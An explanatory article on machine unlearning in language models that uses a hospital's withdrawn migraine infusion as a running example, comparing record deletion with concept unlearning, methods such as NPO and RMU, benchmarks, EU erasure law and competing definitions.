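# Asking a model to forget a concept: unlearning from descriptions and example datasets

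## What a request to forget asks of a trained model

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning concerned with removing information from a trained model, such as one patient's records, a copyrighted novel, or working knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and researchers had to ask what erasure could mean once a company had trained a model on that data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made the question broader. They learn from trillions of words of text, and many people who now want one to forget something have a subject in mind but cannot point to a document.

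A forgetting request is a list of records, a set of examples, or a description in words. The records are training points, the individual items a model learned from. Examples and descriptions usually refer to a concept, which here means anything a request is about beyond particular records, such as a person, a book, a medical practice or a way of behaving.

### Why there is no row to delete

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights. It has no row to delete, as a hospital database does for each patient. Training sets the weights through a process called gradient descent. A program shows the model a small batch of text and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program then uses the gradient of the loss to move the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It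 repeats this with new batches many thousands of times.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why training cannot be reversed for a single record. There is no workable way to compute which weights one training point changed, and by how much. Each update also starts from the weights left by all earlier updates, so a record affects everything the model learns afterwards. And the batches arrive in random order, so two training runs on identical data end in different weights. Inspecting the weights therefore reveals little about which data produced them.

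With language models, another obstacle is that the same fact can appear in many places in the training data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example that Biden is the US president, which was true at the time and appears in news articles, books, casual text messages and the post itself. Removing any one of these would leave the others. So even perfect record deletion, which removes only the influence of specified training points, can leave the fact in the model.

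### The retrained reference

Discarding the model and training a new one without a record is certain to remove that record's influence. Researchers call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the remaining data the "retain set". The new model is the "retrained reference", and most of the field's definitions measure success against it. For large language models, the retain set is usually only a sample of the remaining data or a stand-in for it, often encyclopaedia text, used to preserve the model's other knowledge and skills.

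Exact unlearning produces models that are statistically identical to retrained ones. Because training is random, this means comparing the distributions of models that the two procedures can produce. A difference in weights between two individual models doesn't show whether unlearning was exact. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model using a fraction of the computation needed for retraining, and aims only to get close to the retrained reference. Formal versions define "close" numerically.

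Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They achieved exact forgetting for simpler algorithms by storing what a model had learned as a few sums, so that a record could be forgotten by subtracting it. This took under a second for a malware detector that needed more than a day to retrain. Bourtoule and colleagues achieved exact forgetting in neural networks by splitting the training data into shards and training one model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. Sharding has to be set up before training, so it can't be used on models that already exist, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). They add that the retrained reference is generally unavailable for large language models, since retraining costs too much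 and outside auditors don't have the data.

The retrained reference may still answer questions about the forget set correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that classifies shapes. When the model is retrained without two circles and a star, it still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in its training data, but it fails on the star because few other stars do. Record deletion removes only the extra knowledge the model gained from training on those particular items.

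### Three ways to ask

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on its own guidelines and discharge letters. The hospital then withdraws a migraine infusion after several patients develop heart damage, and wants the model to forget the treatment.

The hospital could have staff search its archive and submit the 214 documents that mention the infusion. This list is already a forget set, so the request needs no interpretation. But the underlying model was trained on journal articles and textbook chapters that recommended the infusion before the hospital obtained it. A reference model retrained without the 214 documents would fulfil the request and very likely still recommend the infusion.

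It could submit an example dataset, such as sixty questions and answers about the infusion written by a pharmacist. These need not have appeared in the training data. They stand for something broader, but as Triantafillou and colleagues observe, a partial set of examples does not uniquely specify the behaviour behind it. Sixty questions about dosage are compatible with "forget this infusion", "forget infusions for migraine" and, for a sufficiently crude algorithm, "forget how to answer questions about dosage".

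The request could also be written in words, such as "Forget the migraine infusion we withdrew in March." This identifies the target better than the sixty examples do, but it gives a training algorithm nothing to compute with. It also leaves the scope open, meaning which facts, phrasings and inferences the request covers. For example, it is unclear whether the model should still know that the treatment existed. A cardiologist may well need the model to recognise late damage in someone who received the infusion last year.

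Requests made through examples or words therefore take two steps. First, a person or program interprets the request, turning it into data or another training signal, such as a rule that scores the model's answers. Then an algorithm updates the model. Qiu and colleagues report that the usual approach is to turn a request about an entity into a request about samples by building a forget set of texts related to the entity. This is called forget-set curation. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole forget set from just the name of a domain. For the hospital's sixty examples, interpretation may only mean deciding whether they are enough or more are needed.

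It helps to treat the steps separately, because failures at different steps can produce the same behavior but need different fixes. If the assistant recommends the infusion again next week, the forget set may have lacked the abbreviation that nurses use for it, or the update may have been too weak.

The examples and the sentence are requests for concept unlearning, which means removing what a model knows about a concept, including what it learned from data that nobody listed. Researchers disagree about whether to call this "unlearning". *Position* (2026) reserves the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the concept.

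### The objective and the scores

Once a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$ exist, most methods fine-tune the model on the same two-part objective. In the form that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, give it, the algorithm looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r).$$

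The forget loss is high while the model still performs well on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, or as its outputs on that set drift from those of the original model. $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. In the hospital example, $D_f$ might hold the pharmacist's sixty answers, and $D_r$ might hold the hospital's current guidelines and ordinary text.

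Scoring has two parts as well: how much the model forgot, and how much collateral loss it suffered, meaning damage to knowledge or skill that the request did not cover. Three test sets recur:

- TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and asks a model fine-tuned on all of them to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent.
- MUSE asks models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and endurance under repeated requests.
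- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in its published version, *The WMDP Benchmark*, on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

TOFU and WMDP define success differently. TOFU uses fictional authors who appear in no model's training data before the fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore build a true retrained reference with little compute, by fine-tuning again without the fictional authors the model should forget. Forget quality on TOFU is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with that reference. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is lenient because failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing there is none. WMDP has no retrained reference. A model does well there when its accuracy falls towards 25 per cent, the score of random guessing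 among four options. Falling accuracy is the more relevant sign for a hospital that wants a model to forget a treatment, whatever the source of that knowledge, but a broken model will also guess at random. The second score helps detect such damage, and usually comes from MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, or MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

Zhu and colleagues combine the two parts into one score, which is half the percentage drop on the target test minus half the average percentage drop on general tests. A single score makes it easier to choose between settings. But the equal weights are a choice, and a hospital might accept far less loss on the general tests than equal weighting allows.

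### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss turns training around. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it. The algorithm takes a passage from the forget set, say the standard dose of the infusion, computes the probability that the model gives to the correct words, and moves the weights so that this probability falls. Written as something to minimise, with $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, the loss is

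$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

This quantity has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of an answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 changes it as much as cutting the probability from certainty to 1 in 100, so the algorithm keeps suppressing answers that the model has, for practical purposes, already lost. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU experiments, forget quality rose briefly and then dropped, general performance fell towards zero, and the model produced gibberish. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth update and declined sharply afterwards. One can stop early, but the best time to stop varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

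### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, NPO, borrows from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and compares the model throughout with a frozen copy of its earlier self. NPO discards the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The loss is then

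$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log(1 + r^{\beta})].$$

The added 1 gives the loss a floor of zero. Its practical effect shows in the gradient, which is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$w = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the model and its frozen copy agree, so $w = 1$ and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. If $\beta = 1$ and an answer's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, $w$ drops to about 0.02, and the algorithm nearly stops updating on that example while it continues with the others. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm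 of that number under NPO.

On TOFU's hardest standard task, forgetting 10 per cent of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving general performance. Up to a point, the retain loss even improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, leaving answers roughly like those of a model never trained on the author. These results cover only facts that one 7-billion-parameter model had recently learned in fine-tuning, and Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than data from a model's original training.

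An NPO-trained model tends to answer questions about the forget set fluently but wrongly. That is fine when the question is about an invented novelist's birthplace, but it is a problem for the hospital when the question is about a dose. The obvious alternative is to train the model to reply "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions.

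### Representation misdirection

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts NPO, which works on the model's outputs, with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on its internal representations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer reads. RMU corrupts the activations partway up the stack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with the WMDP test set.

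1. Keep a frozen copy of the model. Draw one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and hold it fixed throughout.
2. Feed in a passage from the forget set and read the activations at a chosen layer. The forget loss is their squared distance from $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ is a scaling factor that the experimenter sets.
3. Feed a passage from the retain set to both copies. The retain loss is the squared distance between their activations at that layer.
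4. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and of the two before it to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, and repeat with new passages.

After enough rounds, hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations that later layers cannot use, while other text is processed almost as before. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that these activations lower the model's confidence in each token it produces, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

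Li and colleagues' method did not train the model on any WMDP questions. Its biology forget set consisted of research papers, and they hoped that forgetting would spread from these to the whole field. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, while MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. LLMU, an earlier method, reduced biosecurity accuracy only to 59.5 per cent, and it also lowered MMLU to 44.7 and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00.

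RMU also removed introductory virology and basic computer security, which are closely related to the target subjects, and the averages hide this loss. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets from neighbouring subjects, but training on them restored knowledge the model was supposed to lose. They used general Wikipedia text instead, which gives the model little information about where to stop forgetting virology. By the same logic, the hospital's other migraine treatments are what it should worry most about the model forgetting.

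Sources disagree about whether RMU removes knowledge. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression, which stops a model from producing something it may still know. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but warn that many such attempts may work like suppression in practice. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of RMU models to look for surviving knowledge, and these did only slightly better than chance. A LessWrong post takes the opposite view in its title, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*. RMU remains in use as a baseline, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares its new method with both NPO and RMU, using WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure collateral loss.

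### Low-rank adapters

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU each specify a loss. Which weights the algorithm may change is a separate decision, and for reasons of cost the answer is often a low-rank adapter. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced the technique for fine-tuning in general. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer uses

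$$W_0 + BA,$$

with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes: a matrix about 4,096 numbers on a side, and an inner dimension of 8 for the correction. The full matrix then has nearly 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones have 65,536 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Unlearning this way takes little compute and is easy to reverse. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the added matrices as pluggable, so an engineer can also remove them. If the hospital's supplier ships the unlearning as a separate adapter, the original weights still contain everything about the infusion, and anyone who has them can run the model without the adapter.

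## Why people ask for concepts to be forgotten, and the objections

The case for accepting requests made in words or examples has three premises, and the last is the weakest.

People who want something forgotten usually can't see the training data. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, give the example of someone who asks a model to stop reproducing a song. That person doesn't know which passages, quotations or near-duplicates among a trillion tokens let the model reproduce it. Developers have the data but struggle to search it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that deletion laws tend to assume data is filed under a user account, but training data is rarely sorted by the person it concerns.

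The same information also exists in copies that the requester didn't make. The New York Times could list its own articles but, as Liu points out, not everyone who has quoted or reworked them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World.

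Finally, requesters want the knowledge gone, whichever document it came from. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) accordingly defines the ideal forget set as the matching text in the training corpus plus every other text that carries the same information.

If all three premises hold, the requester can't produce a list of records, and a list wouldn't help much anyway. Instead of requiring one, the developer should accept a description or some examples and take responsibility for interpreting them.

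The third premise fails for some people, though. Bogen and colleagues describe a person who objects that a company trained a model on their data without consent. Record deletion may satisfy that person completely, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that other people agreed to share. Triantafillou and colleagues go further and classify privacy requests in general as record deletion. That seems too broad, as the case of a phone number shows.

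### A phone number, a treatment and a style

If a model gives out someone's phone number, a developer could remove every record containing the number and retrain. Bogen and colleagues note that the model might still produce the number, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. Such a lucky guess is a small worry, but their example about health is more serious. A user tells the retrained model a person's address and demographic details, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people. The model can therefore reveal what someone wanted to keep private even after their records are deleted, or when there was no record to delete.

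Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, nevertheless call privacy the most viable application of unlearning, because it involves specific, identifiable data points. That reason holds for a customer's file in a company's fine-tuning data, but much less for a name scattered across the web.

The hospital's withdrawn migraine infusion fits the argument better. Much of the model's information about it came from publications that the hospital can't list, and the hospital has no interest in any particular one. Liu separates requests to correct a model, like this one, from requests to revoke access to private or copyrighted data. Revocation may need proof that the data is gone, but for a correction it may be enough that the model reliably stops giving the old advice. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) covers a similar problem that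 programmers have with outdated library functions.

An artist who wants a model to stop imitating their style can supply samples, but can't gather all their work online or every adaptation by other people. A style is also a pattern across many pictures, so no single picture contains it. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore class this request as concept removal. The artist's legal case is weaker than the practical one. Bogen and colleagues explain that US copyright protects particular expression but not ideas, and a style considered apart from any one picture looks more like an idea.

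### Liu's five forms of unlearning

In 2024 Liu sorted the field into five forms, which differ in how much the requester has to specify:

1. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the listed records.
2. Unlearning through differential privacy adds noise during training, so that the model comes out much the same with or without any one record. Little then remains to be unlearned.
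3. Empirical unlearning with known examples fine-tunes the finished model on a specified forget set. It comes with no guarantee.
4. Empirical unlearning with an underspecified target starts from a concept, a fact or a piece of knowledge that nobody can tie to a definite set of examples.
5. "Just ask" means instructing the model, in its prompt, to behave as if it did not know.

Most techniques for the fourth form are the same as those for the third, with the added step of finding examples. To make a model forget Harry Potter, for instance, researchers had GPT-4 write alternative continuations in which Harry studies baking instead of magic.

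The fifth form leaves the weights unchanged and prompts the model to feign ignorance. It works best on famous subjects such as Harry Potter, since a model needs information about a subject to feign ignorance of it convincingly. A variant puts falsely labelled examples in the prompt and relies on the model to follow them. Liu thought this might work for a fact such as the capital of France, but probably not for toxic language, which can take too many forms to list. Liu guessed in 2024 that fine-tuning steered models better than prompting and was harder to undo, though he thought this might change as models improved.

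The fourth form can leave it unclear how much the model must forget. If it must forget Joe Biden, it is unclear whether it must also forget the colour of his cat, or who it should think Biden is if not a politician. Liu suggests that a fact is harder to remove when more facts depend on it. Car accidents in Palo Alto should be fairly easy to forget, the identity of the US president harder, and the fact that the sun rises every day harder still. Some requests may be impossible to satisfy without leaving the model with contradictory beliefs.

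### Judging the result from the user's side

*ESC*, a paper by Lee, Park and colleagues at the 2025 computer-vision conference CVPR, argues that people who ask a company to remove knowledge from a model expect two things. They expect that the model can no longer use the knowledge and that an attacker can't extract it. A retrained reference model that still answers correctly fails the first expectation, because people see no difference and have little reason to trust that anything was removed.

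Lee and colleagues propose an alternative goal, Knowledge Deletion, which is that the model should do as badly as possible on the forgotten knowledge and as well as possible on the rest. They keep the retrained reference as the standard only for the membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data.

They also found that existing unlearning methods left much of the information about the forgotten images in the model. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which converts a picture into a list of numbers, and a head, which converts those numbers into a label. The methods mostly changed the head. When Lee and colleagues froze the extractor and trained a new head on top, much of the accuracy on the forgotten images returned. Their Knowledge Retention score is the accuracy after this procedure, measured separately for the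 forgotten and the retained data.

Their own method, Erasing Space Concept, needs no training. It runs the forget images through the extractor and collects the resulting features in a matrix $Z_f$. A singular value decomposition,

$$Z_f = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

gives the directions that account for most of those features, in order of importance, as the columns of $U$. The method drops the first few columns to leave $U_P$, and from then on replaces the features $h(x)$ of every image with

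$$U_P U_P^\top h(x).$$

This discards everything along the dropped directions. Other images may also depend on those directions, so a second version learns a mask that removes only parts of them.

The standard is more useful for concept requests than the method. Lee and colleagues worked with image classifiers, and their method still requires the person making the request to supply example images. Anyone who has the original weights can also leave out the projection, just as they could leave out a detachable adapter.

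### What EU law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, but only in certain cases, such as when a company had no lawful ground for processing sensitive data. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people have incorrect data about themselves corrected. In *The AI right to unlearn*, Kolpakov argues that the deeper purpose of erasure is self-determination, meaning that people decide when their past stops defining them. Both rights cover only data about people, so neither helps the hospital with its infusion.

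Whether the rights apply to a trained model depends on whether it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous at the Irish regulator's request (EDPB, 2024). France's regulator, the CNIL, announced its own recommendations in *AI and GDPR* (2025). In the January 2026 version of *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the CNIL takes the view that large language models are generally not anonymous, so both rights apply to them. Bogen and colleagues regard the application of Article 17 to models as still open to debate.

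The CNIL's procedure comes close to accepting requests by example. The CNIL acknowledges that a developer generally can't find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. So the developer may ask the person for prompts that seem to bring out their data, and should also have its own test prompts. The CNIL also wants developers to tell people whether they took a request to be about the training data or the model. Otherwise, a person could receive confirmation that their data had been erased when the model had not changed.

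The developer's obligations then depend on the harm and the cost. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person hadn't objected to the use of their data for training.

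The EDPB launched a coordinated enforcement action on the right to erasure in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In draft guidelines on web scraping adopted in July 2026, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive categories such as health and political opinions, it asks them to filter the data before collection, delete any that they collect anyway, and filter the model's outputs. The EDPB would accept unlearning as an alternative to output filters or retraining only "in the longer term", if algorithms can one day guarantee deletion. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes this candour but criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to match.

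European regulators already accept that people may make requests about themselves without listing records, but they don't yet require anyone to fulfil those requests through concept unlearning.

### Where a request stops

The most obvious objection is that concepts have no clear boundaries. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer would have to remove for a model to forget Spiderman. If the developer removed only the copyrighted pictures, photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes would remain. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would erase the concept but also ruin the model. They see no obvious or appropriate way to turn such an open-ended aim into a task for an algorithm.

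But lists have the same problem. Bogen and colleagues themselves consider a person who wants their images removed from a training set. Before the list can be made, somebody has to decide whether the request covers only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures in which the person is standing in the background. A request in words at least lets the person decide, for example by writing "my portraits, but leave my sister's wedding."

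That reply holds only to the extent that an algorithm can respect the boundary. Jha and colleagues found that forget sets built by searching the training text did not suppress concepts selectively. Some requests may also have no sensible boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts that correspond to a well-defined part of the training data, which excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images.

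### What other people may know

When a model forgets a concept on request, everyone else who uses the model also loses that knowledge. A politician might ask a model to forget a scandal. If a studio has a character removed, parodists lose it too, even though their use may be lawful. Barez and colleagues warn that removing dangerous knowledge can harm beneficial work that depends on the same information. Bogen and colleagues note that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without it.

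The usual reply is that a developer can accept a kind of request without granting every instance. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for the public interest, and the CNIL's public figure example shows a regulator weighing one interest against another. This is true, but the objection still has more force against concept requests than against record deletion, because when a developer removes one newspaper article, the other reports of the scandal remain.

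In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google should remove certain results for searches on a person's name from its European versions. The ruling did not require Google to remove them worldwide, or necessarily to delete them from its underlying storage. An output filter can work in the same way, with different rules for different countries or users, but an edit to a model's weights applies to everyone who uses that copy. This is a smaller problem for the hospital, which runs its own copy.

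### Repeating a secret to have it forgotten

Liu objects to the "just ask" approach because asking a model to forget a home address seems to require stating it. If the person is obscure, the prompt may supply an address that the model had barely learned, and the model might then leak it from the prompt. Bogen and colleagues point out a related weakness in filters, which often have to retain the information they block. They recall that Facebook once asked people to upload their intimate images so that it could recognise and remove copies. The CNIL therefore prefers general rules that detect any kind of personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected. It warns that a blacklist needs protecting, and that its effects on a model's outputs could help an attacker identify the people on it.

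Descriptions partly avoid the problem because they can refer to a secret without containing it, as in "Forget my home address." The developer still has to find out what the model knows, but can do so by querying the model and can delete the resulting forget set after the update, whereas a prompt or blacklist has to keep the secret for as long as it is in use. Under European rules, the CNIL says, companies may use the extra information people supply only to handle their request. People still have to trust the company with that information, and someone trying to hide from a stalker may reasonably prefer not to.

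### Correcting, filtering and retraining

Something other than forgetting may serve the requester better. The closest alternative is model editing, which changes a fact in a trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues say that editing replaces information, while unlearning removes it. Like unlearning, editing has to work across different phrasings. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the answer when someone asks where to find "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower".

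Correction is better than removal when true information can replace the old. The hospital should probably correct its model rather than remove the infusion from it, so that users can learn that the infusion caused heart damage and that doctors no longer use it. The CNIL mentions people whom a model falsely presents as criminals or as dead, and they too would benefit more from a correct answer. But any replacement for a phone number would be either another true fact that the person may want to keep private or a false one, and an artist's style has no correct substitute. In these cases the person needs removal, or at least suppression.

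Output filters are cheaper than changing the model, and regulators already accept them, but they leave the knowledge in the model. Bogen and colleagues also point out that filters are part of the service built around a model, so a developer who publishes the weights can't make other people use the filters.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. Developers retrain periodically anyway, and Liu suggests that a company could collect a year's requests and handle them at the next retraining. But companies normally have a legal deadline of one month to respond, which they can extend by two months, so the CNIL suggests using filters in the meantime. Even with retraining, someone still has to interpret the request and decide what to leave out of the new training data, and the CommonCanvas Mickey shows how easily a careful selection can miss things. Deletion is simple if developers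 keep removable material in an external database, from which the model retrieves it when needed. But Liu notes that paraphrases and quotations may remain in the training data, so the developer has to find those too.

### What policymakers expect of unlearning

Bogen and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on unlearning for legal compliance, and they give five reasons. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it, and removing training data does not reliably suppress the output. Changing a model does not fully control its outputs, because a user can put forgotten information back through the prompt and the model can then reason with it as before. Harmless outputs can also have harmful uses, since a detail about a chemical reaction may be the last piece somebody needs. Finally, both removal and suppression can damage other knowledge in ways that are hard to predict.

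They conclude that policymakers should stop hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They also say that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts, and that researchers should test a method against the specific law it is supposed to satisfy. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad largely agree but are more hopeful about unlearning as a partial remedy. They would match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning up to deletion of the whole model, and combine it with limits on the data companies collect.

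The five mismatches are a convincing objection to anyone who promises a guarantee. They are a weaker objection to the case for concept requests, which needs only that the result be better for the requester than a refusal or a demand for records. Bogen and colleagues partly support the third premise of that case, since they think that in many cases interested parties really care about suppressing outputs. They define removal as applying only to training data, so most attempts to make a finished model forget a concept count as suppression.

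Sources disagree about how much unlearning techniques will improve. Bogen and colleagues thought it unlikely that technical solutions would improve much any time soon, and advised policymakers to lower their expectations. The CNIL has told developers to expect improvement. If unlearning techniques progress, developers will have to grant some requests that they may refuse today.

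## Theory: what counts as forgetting a concept

A definition of forgetting needs a target (the model that a perfect method would produce) and a way to measure how far another model is from it. Researchers have had both for record deletion for years, but for concepts they disagree about the target and about whether to call the task unlearning.

### Record deletion

Write $A$ for the training procedure and $D$ for the training data, so that $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D \setminus D_f)$, trained without the forget set, is the retrained reference. Write $M'$ for the model that an unlearning algorithm returns. Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition that Neel and colleagues published in 2021. An algorithm satisfies it if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set $R$ of possible models,

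$$\Pr[A(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M' \in R] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two models swapped.

$R$ can stand for any checkable property of a finished model, such as recommending the withdrawn migraine infusion. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the property is about equally common among unlearned and retrained models. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is negligible, and 95 per cent of retrained models would recommend the infusion because their training data includes journal articles about it. Then at least 94 per cent of unlearned models must recommend it, so an algorithm that reliably stopped the advice would fail the definition.

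Researchers call an unlearning method certified if it comes with a proof that its result is close to that of retraining. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) points out that a model trained with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, already has such a certificate for deleting a single record. The certificate weakens quickly as more records are deleted, because under the standard bound $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one document, it is 21.4 for the hospital's 214. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is then about two billion, which allows almost any difference between the original model and a retrained one.

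### Self-influence and cross-influence

How much a model loses when a developer deletes a record depends on what else the model could have learned the same thing from. Feldman's memorisation score measures this for one example, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

This is the example's influence on itself. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, because a model predicts "chair" for it only if it was trained on that photograph. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example $x_j$, with $x_i$ still left out.

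In Triantafillou and colleagues' example of two circles and a star, the remaining data has many circles but few stars. To illustrate with invented numbers, if models trained on everything classify one of the circles correctly 99 per cent of the time, and models trained without that circle do so 98 per cent of the time, its self-influence is the difference, 0.01. If the figures for the star are 95 and 20 per cent, its self-influence is 0.75. Record deletion therefore affects the star but has little effect on the circles.

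Every other circle also has almost no influence on its own, because the rest can replace it, yet together the circles are the only reason the model recognises circles. Adding up their individual scores would suggest that the model had hardly learned the concept from any of them.

If a forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the correct way to delete it is to leave the model unchanged. This would apply to the hospital's list if its documents only repeat the journals. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, deletion makes the model worse on those examples only. If both are high, the model also gets worse on other examples.

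### A target for concepts

The definition of concept unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues propose keeps the comparison with retraining and changes what the retrained model leaves out. Let $D_c$ be every training example of the concept. The forget set $D_f$ holds some representative members of $D_c$, and the algorithm succeeds if $M'$ is indistinguishable in distribution from

$$A(D \setminus D_c).$$

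In the shapes example, the concept is "being a circle or a star". The target is a model trained without circles or stars, which is assumed to get all of them wrong and everything else right. The algorithm receives three shapes and has to identify the other circles and stars from them. If the forget set already contains all of $D_c$, the definition reduces to record deletion.

They call this a sketch and leave open how to measure indistinguishability, but it still clearly separates deleting an example from removing a concept. A differentially private model may recognise circles perfectly even though no single circle in its training data had much effect on it. Such a model needs no change to delete one circle but a large change to remove the concept.

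There is also experimental support. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2024), who studied how to remove corrupted training data. Algorithms built for record deletion failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples, as one would expect if the algorithms removed only the influence of the examples they received.

### Whether to call it unlearning

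In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No reserve the word "unlearning" for requests with precisely specified forget sets. They describe most other requests to forget as policy, meaning a decision about what a model should and shouldn't say.

Their best argument is about what it means to claim success. Whether a developer has deleted 214 documents from a model depends on how a model retrained without them would behave. But a claim that the model has forgotten Stephen King also depends on whether the request covered his novels as well as his life, and two developers could reasonably decide that differently. They think better lists wouldn't settle this, because the aim is to control the model's outputs, whichever data they came from. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, so using one of these methods does not by itself justify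 a claim of unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues' definition can also be stricter than a concept request. They imagine a developer that trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to remove them. A model that refuses to repeat those solutions may still be better at mathematics because of them. If retraining without the solutions would have produced a model that was worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too. An algorithm designed to preserve the skill may be useful, but they would not call it unlearning.

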